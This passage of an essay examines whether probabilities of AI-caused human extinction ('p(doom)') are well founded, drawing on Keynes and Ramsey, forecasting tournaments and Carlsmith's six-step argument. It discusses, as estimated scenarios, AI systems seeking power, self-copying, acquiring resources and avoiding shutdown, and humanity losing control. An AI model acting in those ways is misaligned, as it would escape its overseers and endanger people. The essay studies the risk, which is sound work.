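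The two groups' track records also don't show which one to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* examined 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. If the worried forecasters had done much worse than the others, we could have attributed the disagreement to poor judgement on one side.

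The superforecasters and the philosopher Toby Ord, who published his own estimates in 2020, agree on part of the ranking of dangers. Both consider AI more likely to end humanity than nuclear weapons, and nuclear weapons more likely to do so than natural disasters. They agree less closely on the ratios than Hadshar says. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent and that from nuclear weapons at 0.1 per cent, a ratio of 100, while the superforecasters' figures of 0.38 and 0.074 per cent have a ratio of about 5. Ord was also estimating a somewhat broader outcome over a longer period. They disagree about where engineered pathogens rank, since Ord considers them far more likely to end humanity than nuclear weapons, at 3.3 per cent, while the superforecasters consider them less likely to do so, at 0.01 per cent.

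### Supposing that AI advances quickly

Some of the disagreement about extinction by 2100 may be about when advanced AI will arrive rather than how dangerous it would be. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI, which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

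This brought the groups closer in relative terms, as the experts' figure fell from nine times the superforecasters' to six times, but the difference between them grew from about 2 percentage points to 5. By either measure, the groups still disagreed widely about what AGI would do once it existed.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's results from May and June 2026 for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent. If progress is rapid, and AI matches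 or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median is 10 per cent.

Two panel members might both accept these two figures and consider no other scenario. If one thinks rapid progress 25 per cent likely, her probability of doom is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 per cent. If the other thinks it 75 per cent likely, his is 8 per cent. They agree about the danger in each scenario and disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Whether it happens will be known by 2030.

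The panel's experts and the superforecasters gave similar estimates for a smaller disaster. Asked whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median expert said 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, while members of the public said 35 per cent. Such an event resembles accidents and cyberattacks that have already happened, so forecasters have records to reason from. But individuals can disagree even when the medians of their groups are close. On the larger catastrophe, some forecasters expected warning events to lead governments to act before deaths reached 10 per cent of humanity, and others did not.

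### Eight weeks of argument

The most direct evidence about Ramsey's premise comes from a smaller study that followed the tournament. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, in a format that psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. That July the blogger Scott Alexander, who recalls that his own figure had been 33 per cent, criticised the tournament in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions was probably too little. The participants in the smaller study concentrated on this one subject, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

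The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject, many recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists. Members of the two groups debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

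All 22 estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and a collapse, starting before 2100, that left either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Range before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
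| Worried | 25% | 4–65% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

At the end, the least worried member of the worried group still gave a higher probability than the most worried sceptic, but only by 0.4 percentage points. The medians were much further apart, at odds of about 1 to 830 for the sceptics and 1 to 4 for the worried group. Moving the median sceptic to the worried group's median would take evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't.

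Even the small convergence had little to do with argument. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six were responding to news. They said governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4. Only one mentioned something that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

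The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so we can't infer from the study how common such disagreement is. It is also not unusual for adversaries to keep their opinions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations about whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and the rest said it was complicated.

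### What was left when they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the groups disagreed because they had misunderstood each other, since in a final survey each side could state the other's main arguments well. However, the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case included nothing like the first argument on that group's own list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right.

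That omission may matter, because the sceptics' main argument was the reverse of the omitted one. They held that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. If there are five such things, each with an even chance given the ones before, the probability of catastrophe is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. If instead five things all have to go right to avoid catastrophe, again with an even chance each, its probability is 31/32, or about 97 per cent. The participants did not do this calculation, but it shows how people who agree that every step is uncertain can still give catastrophe a very low or a very high probability, depending on whether they break catastrophe or survival into steps.

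The narrow definition of existential catastrophe explains a little of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the medians were still 31 points apart, at 1 per cent for the sceptics and 32 per cent for the worried group. The sceptics' median was about ten times their initial figure for an existential catastrophe, because they thought it much easier to kill most people than to kill everyone.

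The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates. They and the organisers collected about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 points to 21.5.

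The figure is so small partly for a mathematical reason. A coherent person's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Even a sceptic who is willing to change her mind can therefore give at most a 10 per cent chance to her probability ever rising from 0.1 per cent to above 1 per cent, since a 10 per cent chance of reaching 1 per cent already adds 0.1 per cent to the average.

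The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the worried group 40, to a wider set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included a halving of the population and widespread misery. They also agreed that AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 and 88 per cent. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of their disagreement is thus about when things will go badly. They may also disagree more about the thousand-year outcomes than their totals suggest, because people can arrive at similar totals for a mixed set of outcomes while disagreeing about each one.

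Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement to more general differences. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that many other species died out when more intelligent humans arrived. Each side knew about the other's starting point but gave it less weight. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

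Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the study, disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One suspected special pleading unless the worried group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with all precedent has to rely on theory, because precedent counts against the prediction. A third agreed but didn't think this helped the worried group's case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. People with the same evidence can have this dispute because it is about how strongly a kind of evidence supports a conclusion.

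The participants were unsure of their own figures, but they argued as if some figures were better supported than others. One member of the worried group called hers a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and a sceptic considered all long-term forecasts of this sort very unreliable. But another sceptic wrote that the worried group underestimated how many steps a catastrophe would need, and some participants thought the other side had its facts wrong.

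## Which of Ramsey's objections apply to p(doom)

A sceptic in the 2023 debates treated the worried group's estimate as a mistake, saying they had underestimated how many steps a catastrophe would need. Taken strictly, such a complaint assumes that the present evidence fixes one correct p(doom), so that anyone who gives a different figure for the same event and date has misjudged the evidence.

Keynes would probably not have gone so far. He thought the evidence stands in exactly one relation to any conclusion, but he also thought some probabilities have no number, and he might well have included the probability of an AI catastrophe among them. An objection can therefore defeat the strict claim about p(doom) without affecting the *Treatise*. Ramsey complained that Keynes could not explain why probability relations obey the laws of probability. That complaint makes no difference here, because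 both sides in the argument over AI accept that someone who gives catastrophe 5 per cent should give its absence 95.

### Where Carlsmith's six factors come from

Ramsey said that he did not perceive probability relations, and hardly anyone claims to look at the evidence about AI and see a percentage in it. A defender of the strict claim can reply that nobody has to, because people argue for their figures, just as they work out 17 × 23 without seeing the answer at a glance. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives such an argument. He adds two steps to the four described earlier and multiplies all six:

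0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, colleagues' investigations, expert opinion |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning seems useful for many tasks, though specialised systems might do instead |
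| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | Developers don't directly control a trained system's aims, but tests may expose many problems |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, but earlier accidents may teach people caution |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | The damage so far equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of total defeat, but matters look dire |
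| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He had not thought about this step very much |

Each percentage is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so it is correct to multiply them. The product covers only catastrophes that happen through these steps, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for other catastrophes in which AI systems seek power.

Most readers will agree on whether each of Carlsmith's grounds raises or lowers an estimate, but it is much harder to see how the grounds produce the numbers. Someone could accept everything he writes about the third step and still put it at 20 or 60 per cent instead of 40, which would change the final figure to 2.6 or 7.7 per cent. He introduces each estimate with the words "I'm going to say", which fits Ramsey's suggestion that people who estimate a probability are guessing how confident they would be. The argument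 therefore replaces one unexplained number with six. Keynes would have expected this, since he thought every argument rests in the end on relations that people perceive directly.

In May 2022 Carlsmith reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He gave no new factors, but raising the third from 40 to 80 per cent would be enough. If he had learned something new about AI, Keynes could say that both estimates were correct, each relative to the evidence he had at the time. But Carlsmith had also written that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. The evidence did not change with his mood, so on the strict claim most of those figures were mistakes, and he had no way to tell which.

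The changes of mood are also a problem for personalists. A degree of belief that moves tenfold from one day to the next is a poor guide to action, even if personalists can say that each figure truly reported his confidence at the time. Carlsmith also behaves as if he were trying to get something right. He allows for the fact that most people he talks to about AI worry about it, and he restates the argument in three steps, and then in terms of survival, to see whether the wording has influenced him.

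Ramsey's objection succeeds against the exact figure but is much weaker against the judgements in the last column of the table. If governments ignored a series of serious accidents, nearly everyone would agree that catastrophe had become more likely. Keynes thought that most comparisons of probability reduce to simple judgements of this kind.

### What the disagreement adds

Splitting a question into steps would help if people agreed about the steps, but Carlsmith's reviewers did not. Open Philanthropy, where he worked, asked reviewers of his report to give their own figures. On the third step, the philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.1 per cent and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave 75 per cent. Their overall figures were 0.00002 per cent and 65 per cent respectively. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares praised the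 report as clear and well reasoned but thought its figure of 5 per cent much too low.

Carlsmith reports a group of superforecasters' estimates for the same six steps in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They thought the first three steps more likely than he did, at 80, 90 and 58 per cent, and the last three much less likely, at 25, 5 and 40 per cent. Their overall figure was 1 per cent. They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that safe systems would be hard to build, but far less likely that AI systems which had done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to defeat humanity.

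Some of this disagreement is about ethics rather than evidence, so two people could agree on every prediction about AI and still report different p(doom)s. The sixth step is whether it would be an existential catastrophe if humans permanently lost power to AI. Carlsmith points out that this is largely an ethical question, since the answer depends partly on how good a future the AI systems would create. The superforecasters' medians for the six steps multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but with Carlsmith's 95 per cent for the last step they would give about 0.5 per cent.

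Carlsmith lowered his confidence only somewhat after seeing these results. The superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. He suspected that much depended on how people weighed the considerations, and less on which ones they had noticed. He added that good forecasters might weigh them better without being able to explain how in writing.

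This suggestion is the best reply to Ramsey's argument from disagreement. If some people perceive degrees of support more accurately than others, we should expect the others to disagree with them. But we can't tell who the perceptive people are, because accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament did not correlate with beliefs about extinction. Not everyone in the tournament weighed the arguments carefully, either. One participant commented on Carlsmith's post that "barely any arguing happened" in their part of the tournament. However, the long debates in the smaller 2023 study left the two sides almost as far apart as before.

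Ramsey's argument was weak in general, because people agree about urns, Texans and thunderstorms. It is much stronger against the strict claim about p(doom). A correct figure may exist despite disagreement on this scale, but if it does, nearly everyone who has studied the question has missed it, and anyone who has found it can't show that he has. On Keynes's own theory, that person could rationally hold the matching degree of confidence only if he *knew* that the evidence supported the figure.

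### Evidence that nobody has written down

Ramsey also pointed out that everyone gives a coin an even chance of landing heads, though nobody can say exactly what evidence that figure is relative to. The problem is worse for p(doom), because people disagree about the number as well as the evidence. "The present evidence" might mean only published experiments, or it might include companies' unpublished tests, what historians know about arms races and what a retired official remembers about how governments behave in a crisis. Some of this evidence, such as a company's account of its own safety tests, is uncertain, whereas Keynes assumed that we know our ultimate premises for certain.

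Even a careful writer can't list everything that influences him. Carlsmith allows for a background sense that visions of the future "of this type" usually turn out wrong, and adds in brackets that he doesn't know what type that is. That sense may well be sound, since he has presumably read many confident predictions that failed, but it is hard to state as a proposition that could form part of Keynes's h.

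We can avoid the difficulty by stipulating the evidence, as in the case of Tex. A panel could assemble a file of documents and ask how probable a catastrophe is, given what is in the file. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) is a step towards this, since it matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, though it leaves some of the claims outside its scope. Two readers of such a file would at least know what they were disagreeing about. But they would still have to use everything else they know to understand it, and the probability given the file alone isn't the one they need to decide what to do. Ramsey's objection therefore shows that the strict claim is vague, and stipulating the evidence removes the vagueness but narrows the question.

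### Counting futures

Suppose the panel has its file. To calculate a probability from it by Bayes' rule, somebody has to supply a prior. One panel member reasons that doom will either happen or not, sees no reason to favour either, and starts from 1/2. Another lists four futures:

- nobody builds AGI this century
- people build it and keep control of it
- it escapes their control but leaves them alive
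- it kills everyone

She gives each of the four futures the same probability, so the probability of doom starts at 1/4. If she then splits the second future according to whether companies or governments are in control, and again weights all the futures equally, the probability of doom falls to 1/5, though she has learned nothing about AI.

Keynes's restriction on the principle of indifference forbids all of these calculations, because each treats a divisible alternative as a single unit. But anyone can split any description of the future into more detailed ones, so the principle then applies to none of them. Jaynes's methods do not help either, because they need something like a known average or a problem that looks the same in any units, and it is hard to see what would meet that requirement here.

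Another idea is to treat each year without a catastrophe as a successful trial. By Laplace's rule for repeated trials, after n years without one, the probability of at least one in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

For the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the answer depends on when we begin to count:

| Start of the count | Years so far | Probability of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release in 2022 | 4 | 94% |
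| The beginning of AI as a research field in 1956 | 70 | 51% |
| The first *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 0.02% |

These three starting points cover almost the whole range of published p(doom)s. The record also cannot contain a human extinction, however great the danger was, because nobody would have survived to record it.

A defender of the logical view can reply that all three counts are bad reasoning and that we can explain why. Starting in 2022 ignores nearly everything known about how hard it is to kill off humanity, and starting with the first humans assumes that advanced AI would make no difference. These criticisms seem right, and a personalist who holds that any coherent prior is as good as any other can make them only as statements of his own opinion. However, they rule out only some starting points. Ramsey doubted that anyone could state logical conditions that would select one,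 and nobody has done so for p(doom).

### What the evidence supports "for us"

A defender who can't say what a perfect reasoner would conclude may claim only that the evidence supports, say, 10 per cent for beings with our limited insight. Keynes similarly limited his claim when he called probability relative to human powers, and Ramsey answered him with the comparison to a surveyor.

The problem with retreating to the probability "for us" is that the evidence alone does not determine it. Much of the case for worry rests on an argument, also used by Carlsmith, that a capable system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to gain power, because power would help it achieve the goal. This argument is a piece of reasoning that somebody had to think of, not an observation. A perfect reasoner with the same evidence would have taken it into account all along. For ordinary people, a catastrophe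 became more probable on the day they understood the argument, though their evidence had not changed.

It is also unclear who "we" are. If every group's own habits of reasoning set its standard, the superforecasters and the AI safety researchers may both have assessed the evidence correctly, and the strict claim is false. If the best human reasoners set the standard for everyone, we have to identify them, and each side thinks it reasons better about AI than the other. Ramsey's objection is decisive against the retreat. It doesn't affect the original claim that a perfect reasoner would arrive at one figure, but people can't use that figure if they can't work it out.

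### Bets that the winner cannot collect

On Ramsey's own theory, a p(doom) is only the speaker's degree of belief, which we can measure through her choices. But his method needs a pair of outcomes, one with the event and one without, that she values equally. Such a pair is easy to imagine for rain. For extinction, one outcome must be a world in which AI kills everyone, and she must value it as highly as some ordinary world in which it does not. Ramsey imagines an experimenter with the power of the Almighty, who might offer everyone a splendid life until a painless end in 2099. But someone who thinks that nothing could make up for extinction would not treat this as equal to any world in which humanity survives, so *Truth and Probability* provides no way to measure her belief.

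Nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world, so the economist Bryan Caplan bet against it by paying in advance. He gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). *Another End-of-the-World Bet* explains that this gives the pessimist extra money to spend in the last days if he is right. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on its surface. Greg Colbourn later accepted $250 on the same terms.

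Advance payment means that no prize is needed after extinction. It still doesn't reveal the pessimist's p(doom). Let p be his probability that the world will end by 2030, and let d be how much a dollar in 2030 is worth to him now, supposing that he is alive to spend it. He gains from the bet if

100 > 200 × d × (1 − p)

If he values future dollars as much as present ones, d is 1 and he should accept only if p is above 50 per cent. If a dollar loses 5 per cent of its value to him for each year he waits, d is about 0.51 after thirteen years, and he should accept if p is above about 2.6 per cent.

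The terms on which Yudkowsky would take an ordinary loan due in 2030 wouldn't give us d separately, because he wouldn't have to repay that loan either if everyone were dead. A promise to pay $200 in 2030 costs him 200 × d × (1 − p) whether we call it a loan or a bet, so both reveal only the product d × (1 − p). Aumann's example of the man whose wife needed a dangerous operation raised the same difficulty. In effect, Yudkowsky borrowed at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. Someone who would otherwise have paid more on a credit card could profit from that rate even if he thought the world was perfectly safe.

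People also have other reasons to bet. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger wager with Colbourn, who expected AGI within five years and put the probability of doom at about 90 per cent once it arrived. His opponent put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year and wanted the winnings for animal welfare. In discussing the bet, Colbourn agreed that it was valuable partly because it showed how seriously he took the danger, and thought that a smaller sum would have had less impact. The bet confirms that the two men disagree, but it provides very little evidence about either of their stated figures, which differ by a factor of millions.

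Other choices are no easier to interpret. A researcher who gives up a good salary to work on AI safety may think catastrophe 30 per cent likely, or only 1 per cent likely but terrible enough to justify the sacrifice. We can ask her whether she is more confident of doom than of drawing a red ball from a bag in which one ball in ten is red. She can probably answer, but only by consulting her feelings of confidence, a method Ramsey had hoped to avoid.

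### A habit with no record

Ramsey's second standard, which he illustrated with yellow toadstools, was the success of the habit that produced a belief. To apply it to p(doom), we need a set of similar forecasts and a count of how many came true. There have been no human extinctions. We could consider a more general habit, such as trusting long arguments about new technology, but it covers so many different cases that we can learn little about this one from its success rate.

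*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that a forecaster's wider record would not help even if we had it. In its example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before we could expect the first forecaster to score better with 95 per cent confidence, and under another it would take about a trillion. The paper concludes that we have no practical way to detect someone who overestimates rare dangers.

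This is true of a single overall score, but it is quicker to pick out the events to which a forecaster gave 1 per cent and count how many happened. If he gave 1 per cent to 300 independent events whose real chances were one in a million, almost certainly none will have happened. If 1 per cent had been right, the chance of none happening would have been only about 5 per cent. A few hundred forecasts could therefore expose a gross exaggeration. The more serious problem, which Kapoor and Narayanan also raise, is that somebody who is good at judging rare election results or epidemics may have no skill at judging AI.

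When cases were too few, Ramsey proposed to take the chance from a theory of the world. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay gives the fictional example of Sherlock Holmes, who can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel in one of six busts of Napoleon. Nobody understands the arrival of powerful AI well enough to do this. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. The essay considers their assumptions tenuous, and the estimates have no bearing on whether people would keep control.

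Ramsey's account is little help in judging whether a p(doom) is reasonable, because he recommended asking whether the thing believed usually happens in such cases, and here there are no such cases. Without that test, only the requirement of consistency is left, which puts him close to de Finetti. The test can still be applied to the earlier steps of an argument like Carlsmith's, because people make many forecasts about what AI will be able to do by a given date, and within a few years we can see how they turned out.

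### Whether governments should use the numbers

Kapoor and Narayanan object to using p(doom) estimates to justify public policy, but not to making them as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by forbidding companies to release their models openly, owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept. They recognise three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: past cases, a reliable model, and the judgement of someone with a good record. They find that all three fail for extinction by AI, and describe the remaining estimates as feelings dressed up as numbers. They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe that AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

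They are particularly wary of expected-value calculations. Some people consider extinction immeasurably bad because it would also prevent all future lives. Even a minute probability, multiplied by a loss of that size, makes AI the most urgent problem in the world, and it hardly matters whether the probability was 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept in principle that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they deny that one person's probability gives a government grounds for imposing burdens on somebody else. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, therefore seems unfair to dismiss their essay as a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning. Personalists can't easily answer the essay, because their theory explains how a minister may rationally have a p(doom) of 20 per cent but gives a citizen whose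 own figure is 0.1 per cent no reason to defer to him. Keynes wanted the evidence to supply that reason.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for events like these are useful in general and can be useful for policy. She disclosed that she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus. A summary of her post lists accountability as one benefit, since stated probabilities let others see who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good argument for forecasting milestones, which Kapoor and Narayanan also support, but it doesn't apply to extinction because nobody could hold a forecaster to account afterwards.

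A more basic reply is that a government can't avoid acting on some view of the risk. Suppose a rule would cost £1 billion and would halve the probability p of a disaster that would cost £1 trillion. In billions, the expected benefit is

p/2 × 1,000

which exceeds the cost if p is above 0.2 per cent. A government that weighs costs against benefits and rejects the rule is acting as if p were lower than that, even if it refuses to name a figure. Kapoor and Narayanan could say that governments should not always decide in this way, and that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to make the case for it. But they go further and assert that restrictions on AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. As one reader commented under the essay, someone who distrusts all such forecasts isn't well placed to make that one.

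A government considering a rule on AI needs two probabilities of doom instead of a single p(doom), one if the rule is in force and one if it is not. To estimate the danger from an asteroid, we can leave out human efforts to divert it and then ask what those efforts would achieve. We can't do this with AI, which exists only because people build it, and whose makers try to keep it under control simply to sell a product that works. If a is doom, b is the rule being in force and h is the evidence, the two probabilities in Keynes's notation are a/(b and h) and a/(not-b and h). People who disagree about both can still agree that the first is lower.

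### Figures that the evidence rules out

The evidence may exclude some p(doom)s without selecting one. Nothing we know makes a catastrophe impossible, so zero is a bad estimate, and no later evidence could raise it for someone who starts there. Near-certainty is hard to defend on Carlsmith's route, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps, because the product can't be greater than the smallest of them. If the evidence leaves it even slightly doubtful that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to total defeat, nobody can be 99.9 per cent sure of a catastrophe by this route. Someone that confident needs other routes to extinction.

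This fits Keynes's theory better than the strict claim does. Keynes held that a probability without a number can still lie between two numbers. Ramsey noted in *Truth and Probability* that the degree of belief such a probability justifies would also have no number. A person who says exactly 10 per cent may be claiming more than the evidence supports, even if 10 per cent lies between the two numbers.

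The width of the limits depends on the factors. If each of Carlsmith's six could be 10 percentage points higher or lower, with the last capped at 100 per cent, the product would range from 1.6 to 12.7 per cent. His own low and high estimates gave about 1 and 40 per cent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, treats such factors as uncertain over several orders of magnitude and finds that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent, with a best estimate of 1.6. But the typical figure in a spread may be a poor guide to action. If you think the right figure is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 30 per cent, the median is 1, but a bet should use the average, which is just over 10. That average depends on treating the three figures as equally likely, and someone who thinks the evidence supports only a range will say that it doesn't support those weights.

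A range of probabilities can be enough for a decision. If the evidence confines the risk to between 1 and 40 per cent, the £1 billion rule is worthwhile throughout that range. A rule that achieved the same reduction for £50 billion would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 10 per cent, so two ministers could reasonably disagree about it. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend policies that suit many estimates of the risk, though they want these policies to help even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

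It is hard to say who sets the limits. If we exclude only the figures that every informed person rejects, we exclude almost nothing, because informed people have given figures from far below one in a million to 99.9 per cent. If we exclude more, we have to tell some of them they are wrong. We can give reasons, such as that a sceptic has treated the absence of past extinctions as conclusive, or that a pessimist has ignored people's ability to respond to early accidents. Such reasons can show that an estimate is badly supported without showing what it should have been. They are much less convincing near the limits, because nobody has explained why an estimate of 40 per cent would be consistent with the evidence but 45 would not.
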